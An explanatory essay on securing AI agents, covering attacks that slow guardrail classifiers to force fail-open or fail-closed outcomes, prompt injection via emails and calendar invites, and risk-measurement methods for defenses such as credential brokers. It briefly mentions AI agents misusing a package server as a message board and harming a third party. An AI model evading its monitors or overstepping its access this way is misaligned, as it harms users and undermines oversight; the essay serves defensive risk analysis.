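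Guardrails aren't generally easy to slow down. Six earlier methods of making language models do excess work increased the guardrails' output by at most 20%. The researchers tested research systems with guardrails they had set up themselves, so the results don't show how often such attacks happen or whether they would work on a particular commercial product.

Claude Code's classifier is probably less exposed than Zhou and colleagues suggest. They compare auto mode to their coding agent, in which one model does the work and judges the risk with the hostile text in its context. Anthropic instead uses a separate classifier that doesn't read tool output, and its fast check produces only a one-word answer, which an attacker can't make longer. Codex's reviewer reads tool output and reasons before answering, so it is closer to the guardrails in the tests.

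Heavy use alone can make a guardrail unavailable. Claude Code's classifier normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5, whichever model the agent uses. If Sonnet 5 is overloaded, otherwise working agents on other models can lose the classifier that approves their actions. Anthropic can also switch auto mode off from its own servers. A shared classifier therefore has some of the same weakness as CrowdStrike's sensor.

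### Failing open or failing closed

A time limit prevents a single check from running for 12 minutes, but the system needs a rule for actions whose checks didn't finish. Zhou and colleagues tested both possible rules on a web agent given ten shopping tasks, with a limit of 30 seconds per check.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Checks that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 0 |
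| Attack, unfinished checks allow the action | 6 of 10 | 17 |
| Attack, unfinished checks block the action | 3 of 10 | 34 |

When the system failed open, the agent entered payment details and made a purchase without a completed review. When it failed closed, it blocked 34 of the agent's 55 actions. The differences in task completion could easily be due to chance, since there were only ten tasks, but the unreviewed purchase and the blocked actions follow directly from the fail-open and fail-closed rules.

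Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker wins whichever rule the owner chooses. This is true if any disruption satisfies the attacker, but the two outcomes are rarely equally bad for the owner. A delayed purchase usually does less harm than an unauthorized one. The owner can also set a different rule for each kind of action, so that when the guardrail doesn't answer in time, a web search that reveals nothing private goes ahead but a payment is blocked. An attacker who wants money then gains little from slowing the guardrail down.

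Claude Code uses several rules of this kind. The table combines those in Anthropic's guide to permission modes with those in Anthropic's *Error reference*.

| What goes wrong | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| The classifier's model is overloaded | Withholds approval, and the agent can try again |
| The classifier gives an unreadable answer | Blocks the action |
| The conversation is too long for the classifier | Asks the user, if one is present |
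| Anthropic has switched auto mode off | Starts new sessions with manual approval |
| The classifier blocks many actions in an unattended run | Refuses the action and lets the agent keep working |
| A separate safety check refuses to let the classifier review a helper agent's finished work | Passes on the results with a warning that they are unreviewed |

Nearly all of these rules fail closed or return the decision to a person. The exception is the helper agent's work, which Claude Code passes on unreviewed. The helper's individual actions have already been through the usual checks, but the main agent has to decide how far to trust the result. Reading and ordinary edits in the project folder continue in every case, so an outage doesn't stop all work.

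Asking the user is safer than letting the action through, but it relies on the user's attention, and the classifier was added because users were inattentive. After weeks without prompts, the user may also have less practice at judging commands. An outage could bring many prompts at once to someone supervising several agents.

### Cheaper checks, cost limits and fixed rules

#### Cheaper first checks

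A quick check can handle easy cases before a slower model looks at the rest. *SHIELD* (Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense against requests that make a language model do excessive work. It compares each request with known attacks, which takes 97 milliseconds, and searches for known attack phrases, which takes 63 milliseconds. A model then examines whatever remains, which takes 1,600 milliseconds.

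This order saves time on known attacks but not on harmless requests, which have to pass all three checks. Claude Code's classifier works the other way around, with a fast check that immediately clears more than 90% of harmless actions. Anthropic's order saves much more time for a coding agent, because nearly all of the agent's actions are harmless.

A quick filter also helps only if it detects the problem. Zhou and colleagues ran a common prompt-injection detector on their inputs, and it rated each one less than 0.1% likely to be an injection.

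#### Capped cost

Sivaroopan and colleagues recommend tightly limiting how much text the guard model can write, which is practical because the model only has to give a verdict. If the guard model reaches the limit while checking a request, they suggest treating the request as suspicious and saving it for a person to inspect. This approach fails closed and gives staff a record of possible attacks, but it also adds to their workload.

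A limit on each check doesn't cap the number of checks. In the web agent test, the average delay per step was 57.5 seconds when checks that hit the limit blocked the action, and 35.3 seconds with no limit. Blocked agents may have kept trying, which would explain why the limit didn't save time. Claude Code and Codex address this problem with rules that halt an agent after repeated denials.

Buying a better model may not reduce the delay. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognizing both risks and what the user wanted. But Zhou and colleagues report that more capable guardrail models could take longer on their inputs. In the web agent tests, however, a reasoning model slowed down less than a simpler one. An owner would need to test a new model for speed under attack as well as accuracy.

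#### A separate guardrail for each user

Separate guardrails prevent one user's slow check from delaying everyone else, but they don't shorten the check. In another of Zhou and colleagues' tests, three agents each had their own guardrail call, and one document that reached all three caused three long checks. The owner also pays for capacity that is idle most of the time. A cheaper option is for users to share one guardrail service, with a limit on how much of it each can occupy.

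Separation also has to extend to the underlying model. If each user has a separate guardrail but all the guardrails send requests to the same overloaded model, they will still fail together.

#### Rules that need no model

Fixed rules keep working when the classifier is slow or unavailable, and persuasion can't override them. In Claude Code, a rule that forbids a command applies in every mode. An instruction in the conversation, such as "don't push", is less dependable because the classifier has to reread it from the conversation at each check, and Claude Code may drop it when shortening a long conversation. Claude Code also has a mode that runs only approved tools and refuses everything else, so it never waits for a decision. This mode suits repetitive jobs such as running tests, but not jobs with unpredictable steps.

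OpenAI advises users who see too many reviews to adjust the sandbox before loosening the reviewer's policy. They can let the agent write to one more folder or allow a specific command, such as a project's test command, as long as the rules stay narrow.

In OpenAI's illustration, the sandbox handled 93% of actions without any review. If the company in the earlier example did the same, only 720 of its 10,000 harmless actions would need review, and a 1% false-alarm rate would stop about 7 a day instead of 100. But the reviewer would never see the other 9,280, so their safety would depend entirely on the sandbox.

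## How to count relocated risk

An error rate measures how often one check fails. To decide whether a defense is worth installing, an owner also needs to know how much damage each failure would do and whether the defense makes new kinds of loss possible. Four methods help answer these questions.

| Method | Result | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss and largest single loss | The average yearly loss, and the most that one event could cost | A probability and a cost for each event |
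| Attack-surface metric | A weighted count of the points an attacker can use | A list of those points, with scores for harm and effort |
| Attack–defense tree | The chance or cost of reaching an attacker's goal | A map of attacks and defenses, with a number for each basic step |
| Weighted displacement quotient | The share of a measured improvement that reappeared elsewhere as new harm | Incident counts before and after, including for a group without the defense |

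The quotient needs incident records, so an owner can calculate it only after installing the defense. The other methods use estimates, so they can help the owner decide whether to install it.

### Expected loss for fifty agents

Suppose a company runs fifty agents, each with its own key to a cloud service. Each agent has a 10% chance per year of a compromise in which its key is stolen, and a stolen key costs the company $20,000. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The *expected loss* is the probability of each event times its cost, summed over all events. Here it is 50 × 10% × $20,000, or $100,000 a year.

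The company then moves the keys into a credential broker. Each year, there is a 1% chance that a break-in at the broker exposes all fifty keys. Compromised agents can no longer reveal their keys, but they can still misuse them through the broker, at an average cost of $4,000 per compromised agent.

| Source of loss | Without the broker | With the broker |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of keys from agents | 50 × 10% × $20,000 = $100,000 | $0 |
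| Theft of all fifty keys from the broker | None | 1% × $1,000,000 = $10,000 |
| Misuse of keys through the broker | None | 50 × 10% × $4,000 = $20,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | $100,000 | $30,000 |

The residual risk is therefore $30,000 a year. The $10,000 for theft from the broker is clearly relocated risk. The $20,000 for misuse is harder to classify, because a compromised agent could always have misused its key, but the misuse now passes through the broker.

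The same calculation shows how likely a break-in at the broker would have to be before the broker stopped reducing expected losses. Let *N* be the number of agents, *p* each agent's yearly chance of compromise, *V* the loss from a stolen key, *m* the loss from misuse by one agent, and *q* the broker's yearly chance of a break-in.

Expected loss without the broker = *N* × *p* × *V*

Expected loss with the broker = (*q* × *N* × *V*) + (*N* × *p* × *m*)

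Break-even value of *q* = *p* × (1 − *m*/*V*) = 10% × (1 − 4,000/20,000) = 8%

The broker lowers the expected loss if its chance of a break-in is below 8%. The number of agents cancels out, so this break-even point is the same for a company with five agents as for one with five hundred. But if the broker costs $30,000 a year to run, the break-even point for fifty agents drops to 5%. With five agents, the broker would save at most $8,000 a year, which is less than it costs to run.

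Expected loss doesn't show whether losses come a few at a time or all at once. Without the broker, if the compromises are independent, the company loses about five keys in a typical year. The chance of losing more than twelve is about 0.1%, and the chance of losing all fifty is 1 in 10⁵⁰. With the broker, the company has a 1% chance each year of losing $1,000,000 at once. A company that couldn't survive such a loss might reasonably refuse the broker even though it cuts the average loss by 70%. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) similarly uses one measure for expected damage and another for the most damage an attacker can do on a given budget.

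The company could instead run five brokers with ten agents each. If each broker had a 1% chance of a break-in each year, the expected loss from theft would still be $10,000, but one break-in would cost $200,000. The chance of at least one break-in a year would rise to 4.9%. This arrangement limits the damage only if the brokers don't share a weakness, such as a single master secret.

### When every agent has the same flaw

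The fifty agents are unlikely to be compromised independently, because they probably run the same model and software, and an attacker can send one hostile email to all of them. At the opposite extreme from independence, a single attack compromises all fifty in 10% of years, and none are compromised in the other 90%.

| | Expected yearly loss | Yearly chance of losing all fifty keys |
|---|---|---|
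| Independent compromises, no broker | $100,000 | Almost zero |
| Independent compromises, broker | $30,000 | 1% |
| One shared flaw, no broker | $100,000 | 10% |
| One shared flaw, broker | $30,000 | 1% |

The expected loss doesn't change, because averages add up the same way whether or not the events are linked. But the broker's effect on the worst case reverses. If the agents are independent, the broker creates the danger of losing every key, whereas if they share a flaw, it makes that loss ten times less likely.

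Real agents fall somewhere in between. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, ran the same attacks repeatedly against fifteen combinations of agent software and model. One attack succeeded in 7 of 20 runs (35%) against one combination. At that rate, an attack sent once to each of the fifty agents would compromise 17 or 18 of them on average, and repeated attempts would compromise more.

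A company can compare the chance of a break-in at the broker with the chance of an attack that takes every agent's key. The broker makes a total loss more likely only if the break-in is more likely than the attack. If the chance of a break-in is 1% a year, the company would have to believe that such an attack on its agents happens less than once a century.

The agents and the broker can also fail together. Suppose the 1% covers only attacks by outsiders, and each compromised agent has a 1.5% chance of breaking into the broker. With about five compromised agents a year, the broker's total chance of a break-in rises to about 8%, and the saving disappears. OpenAI's call for independent controls applies here too, because multiplying two small probabilities gives the right answer only if the failures are independent.

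### Do invented probabilities mean anything?

Nobody has published how often attackers break into credential brokers, so the 1% is a guess. A result such as $30,000 looks like a measurement, and a manager may forget that it depends on a guess. This is a good objection to quoting the total, and a fair reason never to report it without the assumptions.

The objection is weaker when the calculation is used to make a choice, because the choice depends only on which side of the break-even point the broker falls. Suppose the company thinks each agent's yearly chance of compromise is between 5% and 20%, and the cost of misuse is between $1,000 and $10,000.

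| Assumptions | Break-even chance of a break-in at the broker |
|---|---|
| Agents are rarely compromised, and misuse is expensive | 5% × (1 − 10,000/20,000) = 2.5% |
| The original example | 8% |
| Agents are often compromised, and misuse is cheap | 20% × (1 − 1,000/20,000) = 19% |

If the yearly chance of a break-in is below 2.5%, the broker lowers the expected loss for any values of the other numbers within these ranges. Above 19%, it never does. The company can therefore judge whether a break-in is less likely than once in forty years instead of naming an exact probability, which is still hard but easier to argue about. A well-isolated broker with a dedicated security team might meet that standard, but one set up in an afternoon and left open to the internet probably wouldn't.

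If the company's estimate for the broker runs from 1% to 15%, the calculation can't settle the matter, but it can still show what to work on. For example, narrower permissions limit the damage from misuse, which raises the break-even point and leaves more room for error in the estimate for the broker.

An attack path that nobody has listed counts as zero risk, however wide the ranges for the other paths are. Few people estimating the risks of OpenAI's package server would have listed agents using it as a message board.

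### Weighing the attack surface

Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, avoid probabilities altogether. They count three kinds of resource that an attacker can use:

- *Methods* are the functions in a program that take in data or send it out.
- *Channels* are the connections an attacker can use to reach those functions, such as network sockets.
- *Data items* are files, cookies and other stored data that both the attacker and the system can use.

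Each resource gets a score for its *damage potential* and another for the *effort* an attacker needs to use it. For a method, the damage potential reflects the privileges it runs with, and the effort reflects the access rights an attacker must first obtain. The attack surface is then three separate sums:

Methods: Σ (damage potential ÷ effort)

Channels: Σ (damage potential ÷ effort)

Data items: Σ (damage potential ÷ effort)

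Manadhata and Wing's measure resembles the formula for expected loss, with the damage–effort ratio in place of the size of the loss. They set the probability that each resource has an exploitable flaw to 1, because nobody can reliably predict which code will have flaws.

In a loose application to the fifty agents, a method that can expose one key has a damage potential of 1 and an effort of 1. Without the broker, the fifty methods total 50. With it, each agent's method allows only misuse, which does a fifth as much damage as theft, so the fifty methods total 10. The broker adds a method that could expose all fifty keys. If using it takes ten times the effort, it contributes 50 ÷ 10 = 5, and the overall total falls from 50 to 15.

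The other two sums increase because the broker adds a connection for every agent and a new store of data. Manadhata and Wing compare each sum separately, so the broker improves one and worsens two. The improvement also depends on the chosen weights. If breaking into the broker took no more effort than fooling an agent, the total for methods would rise to 60. Manadhata and Wing acknowledge that the exact values are subjective and recommend testing how much they affect the result.

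Assuming a flaw everywhere also has a drawback, because a carefully tested broker gets the same score as a poorly tested one if both have the same functions, connections and files. Manadhata and Wing intend this, because they want to measure a system's design separately from the quality of its code. But an owner choosing between two brokers needs to know about both the design and the code quality.

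Adding a broker also exposes a weakness in the score that they describe themselves. They imagine one system with 1,000 entry points that each have a ratio of 1, and another with a single entry point whose ratio is 999. The first gets the worse score, although they consider it intuitively more secure. They don't expect this problem in practice, because they compare only similar systems, such as two versions of one program. But adding a broker makes the two versions dissimilar in this way, since it replaces fifty small targets with one large one.

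The metric works better as a reminder to remove things. Manadhata and Wing prove that a new version that only adds resources always has a larger attack surface and more potential attacks, so a defense can lower the measurement only if it removes or weakens something already there. Manadhata and Wing also found that most of the security patches they examined, in programs such as Firefox, lowered the measurement.

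### Trees in which defenses have attacks of their own

An *attack tree* shows how attacks combine, which a list of entry points doesn't. It starts from the attacker's goal and divides it into steps. A goal may need every step below it or only one. *Attack–Defense Trees*, by Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, adds defenses, which can appear at any level of the tree. A defense can counter an attack, and another attack can then counter that defense.

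The last feature makes these trees suitable for showing relocated risk. According to the survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), an older type, the defense tree, allowed defenses only at the ends of the branches. It could show that a broker protects a key, but not an attack on the broker.

If the steps are independent, three rules give the probability of reaching the goal, starting from the basic steps and working upward:

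- If the attacker needs every step, multiply the probabilities: *p*₁ × *p*₂
- If any step is enough, calculate the chance that at least one works: 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)
- If a defense counters an attack, multiply the attack's probability by the chance that the defense fails: *p* × (1 − *d*), where *d* is the chance that the defense works

A defense that stores something valuable, such as a broker, has to appear in the tree twice, once as a barrier to the old attack and once as a target for a new one. Suppose the attacker wants one particular agent's key. If the tree has only one attack, fooling the agent (10%), which the broker counters, and a break-in at the broker (1%) counters the broker, the rules give 10% × 1% = 0.1%. The true figure is 1%, because an attacker who breaks into the broker gets the key without having to fool the agent.

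A different mistake appears when the tree covers all fifty agents. A break-in at the broker then belongs on fifty branches, one for each key. A program that treats these as fifty independent events calculates a 39.5% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of losing at least one key and a practically zero chance of losing all fifty. Both chances are really 1%, because a single break-in exposes all the keys. Whoever builds the tree has to mark the fifty break-ins as the same event and use a method that can handle repeated events.

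*ADTool* (2013) describes a program that recalculates the whole tree whenever the user changes a number, which makes it practical to test a range of estimates. The program can also use cost, time or the attacker's skill instead of probability, which helps when an owner can estimate how hard an attack would be better than how often it would happen.

Using fixed probabilities also treats attacks as random, whereas attackers look for the easiest path. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025) models an attacker and a defender who each choose which steps to take, and assigns costs to those steps. In the broker example, 1% might have been a fair estimate when the keys were spread among the agents. Once the broker holds keys worth $1,000,000, a skilled attacker has more reason to spend months attacking it.

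### Measuring displacement after the fact

Criminologists face a similar problem when a police operation reduces burglary in one neighborhood, because the burglars may have moved to the next. To measure this displacement, Bowers and Johnson (2003) introduced the *weighted displacement quotient* in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*. It compares crime counts in the treated area (*T*), the surrounding area where crime might go (*D*) and a control area (*C*), with subscript 0 for counts before the operation and 1 for counts after.

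Quotient = (*D*₁/*C*₁ − *D*₀/*C*₀) ÷ (*T*₁/*C*₁ − *T*₀/*C*₀)

Dividing by the control area's crime figure removes changes that happened everywhere. When crime has fallen in the treated area, a positive quotient means that the surroundings improved too, and a negative one means that they got worse. At −1, they got worse by as much as the treated area improved.

*A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions* (Wheeler and Ratcliffe, 2018) uses an example adapted from a scheme to reduce crime in rental housing in Lancashire, England. Crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the treated area and from 178 to 157 in the nearby area, but rose from 308 to 318 in the control area. Dividing the nearby area's change by the treated area's change, each measured relative to the control area, gives a quotient of 0.26. Because the quotient is positive, there was no sign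 that crime had moved to the nearby area.

For agents, the surrounding area can be something other than a place. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises evaluators to have a logical reason to expect displacement to a particular place, target, tactic, time or type of crime. A company that installs a broker has good reason to look for misuse of permitted access. It should also look beyond its own systems, since OpenAI's agents did their worst harm to Hugging Face.

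Suppose a large company installs a broker for half of its agents and counts incidents in the year before and the year after. The numbers in this example are also invented.

| Incidents | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Key thefts, agents with the broker | 40 | 10 |
| Misuse of permitted access, agents with the broker | 10 | 25 |
| Key thefts, agents without the broker | 40 | 40 |

The quotient is (25/40 − 10/40) ÷ (10/40 − 40/40) = −0.5, or one extra case of misuse for every two thefts prevented. Because the quotient gives every incident the same weight, it makes the broker look only half as good as the fall in thefts suggests. If a theft costs $20,000 and a case of misuse $4,000, the broker prevented $600,000 of theft and added $60,000 of misuse, which offset only a tenth of the benefit.

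The control group is often the hardest part to get. The American chip-card figures had none, which is one reason they couldn't show conclusively how much fraud the chip moved.

Small counts cause another problem. Wheeler and Ratcliffe point out that the quotient becomes unstable when its denominators are close to zero, and that it has no simple margin of error. They propose subtracting instead of dividing, with a second control group (*K*) to match the surrounding area:

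Difference = (*T*₁ − *T*₀) − (*C*₁ − *C*₀) + (*D*₁ − *D*₀) − (*K*₁ − *K*₀)

The standard error is the square root of the sum of all eight counts. If the agents without the broker had 10 cases of misuse in each year, the difference is −30 − 0 + 15 − 0 = −15, and the standard error is √185, or 13.6. The result is 1.1 standard errors below zero, short of the 1.3 that Wheeler and Ratcliffe require for even weak evidence. The fall in thefts alone is 2.6 standard errors. The company could be fairly confident that thefts had fallen, but not that total incidents had.

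Real data from agents would probably be even less certain, because the test assumes that incidents occur independently, which is false when one injection reaches twenty agents. Neither formula can detect the risk of a rare disaster. A broker with a 1% yearly chance of a break-in has a 95% chance of going five years without one, and its records would then show no sign of the risk.

### How agent-security papers report residual risk

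In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) score risk before and after adding defenses. They demonstrated 14 threats to users of Google's Gemini assistants, delivered through emails, calendar invitations and shared documents, and rated each with a method adapted from a car-industry standard. The impact score is the highest score among four kinds of harm: financial, operational, physical or mental, and privacy. The likelihood score is the average of six ratings from 0 to 3, and a matrix combines the two scores into a risk level.

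Nassi and colleagues rated ten of the 14 threats as high risk or worse. They then considered five defenses and judged what an attacker would need to get past them. With the defenses in place, they rated no threat above medium.

| Likelihood factor | Rating with the defenses (3 = easiest for the attacker) |
|---|---|
| Equipment | 1 |
| Expertise | 1 |
| Window of opportunity | 3 |
| Knowledge of the system | 0 |
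| Preparation time | 0 |
| User interaction | 2 |
| Average | 1.17 |

An average below 1.2 counts as "unlikely", so the result barely qualifies. If an attacker could prepare in under a month instead of several months, the average would be 1.33, and the six threats rated medium would all become high. Labels such as "medium" rest on guesses, as dollar amounts do, but they make it harder to see how small a change in a guess would change the rating.

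These ratings are judgments about hypothetical attackers, not results from tests of the defended system. Nassi and colleagues gave all five threat classes the same six ratings, even though they assigned one defense to one class and all five to two others.

Nassi and colleagues also lowered only the likelihood of the original threats. No row covers the defenses themselves, although these include a component that runs a session with and without outside data and compares the outcomes, and several rules that ask the user for confirmation. They left out a proposed countdown before risky actions because it would make users responsible for stopping attacks. Confirmation prompts do much the same, and the evidence on approval fatigue suggests that they deserve their own row. For the fifty agents, this method would show that theft from an agent had become less likely, but not that the company could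 now lose every key at once.

By contrast, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes residual risk in words instead of scoring it. The survey recommends a combination of defenses for each of seven kinds of attack and lists what each combination fails to cover. Some of these gaps are failures of the defenses themselves. For tampered tools, Chu recommends cryptographic signatures but notes that a vendor whose tools carry valid signatures may have been compromised. For poisoned memory, Chu recommends checking an entry against several sources but notes that the sources may agree on a malicious entry.

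Chu's lists are better than numbers that leave these failures out, because an owner can use them to decide where to look next. But they don't give the likelihood or severity of each failure, so an owner can't tell whether a combination of four defenses is worth having. They also omit some of the risks the defenses add. For example, one recommended defense is a log of the agent's tool calls, which could hold sensitive data.

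Han's experiments come closer to measuring how much depends on one component. Most tests report only the share of attacks that succeed. Han also records whether the model refused the malicious request, began it and stopped, or tried to carry it out but was blocked by the surrounding software. In one combination, no attack succeeded even though the model never fully refused, and Han credits the agent software with stopping the attacks. The usual success rate of 0% would not show that the owner was relying on that software alone.

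Han also tested the effect of removing a defense. One agent program puts a warning label on messages from other agents, telling the model to treat them as untrusted. With the label, one attack never succeeded in 20 runs. When Han replaced the warning with neutral wording, the attack succeeded in 60% of runs. The effect is this large partly because Han chose the attack and model for which the agent programs had differed most.

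The label is a good defense in this test, and the agent now depends on it heavily. An attacker who could forge a reassuring label might get much the same result as one who removed the warning. Han identifies forgery as an attack but leaves it to future work, so the test measures the risk the label prevents but not any risk it adds.

### What NIST and the Frontier Model Forum offer

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes an AI Risk Management Framework that organizations can use to identify, measure and manage risks. Chu finds its vocabulary useful but finds no procedures in it made for agents. In Chu's reading, the framework treats risks as separate, identifiable events, which suits a break-in at the broker but poorly suits an instruction that an attacker plants in an agent's memory weeks before it takes effect.

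The Frontier Model Forum's brief separates *deterministic* controls, such as a sandbox's network rules, from *probabilistic* ones, such as a classifier that flags attacks. This distinction helps with counting relocated risk. A classifier's error rate can go into an expected-loss calculation, but a network rule either covers a path or doesn't, so the owner has to estimate the chance that the rule is wrong or incomplete. The brief gives no method for scoring the risk that remains after either kind of control.

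According to the Forum, the risk from a tool depends on what data it can access, what it can change and whether it can communicate with the outside. The Forum applies this test to the tools an agent uses, but an owner could also apply it to defenses to count relocated risk. A credential broker is risky on all three counts, because it holds every key, can act at every service those keys open, and has to send requests outside to do its job.

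The Forum also notes that developers, deployers, tool providers and users control different parts of an agent system. In the broker example, the vendor knows how the software stores keys and the company knows how much damage a stolen key would do, so neither can calculate the relocated risk alone.

### A before-and-after record

A short written record can hold the information all these methods need. The table lists six questions that apply to any defense and gives the answers for the fifty agents.

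| Question | Before: each agent holds its own key | After: one broker holds all the keys |
|---|---|---|
| What does the defense add? | Nothing | The broker's software, its key store, its administrators' accounts and a connection from every agent |
| What does that component hold? | Each agent holds one key, worth $20,000. | Fifty keys, worth $1,000,000, and records of their use |
| Who can reach it? | Anyone who can put text in front of an agent | All fifty agents, the administrators, and anyone who can connect to the broker over the network |
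| Who depends on it? | One agent depends on each key. | All fifty agents |
| How does it fail? | An agent gives away its key (10% a year for each agent). | A break-in exposes every key (1% a year), compromised agents misuse their keys (10% a year for each agent), or an outage stops all the work. |
| What happens if the owner removes it? | Not applicable | The keys go back to the agents, and the expected loss returns to at least $100,000. |

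Filling in the record can reveal costs that the calculation left out. The expected loss of $30,000 does not include outages, but all fifty agents stop when the broker stops working. If each hour of lost work costs $2,000, 35 hours of outages a year would cancel the $70,000 that the broker saves.

The answers also go out of date. Who can reach the broker changes whenever the company connects another agent, and the value of what it holds changes whenever a key gains permissions. The last row deserves particular attention because owners tend to give agents more freedom once a defense is in place. If the company has meanwhile given its agents more powerful keys, worth $30,000 each, removing the broker would leave it with an expected loss of $150,000 a year, 50% more than before it installed the defense.
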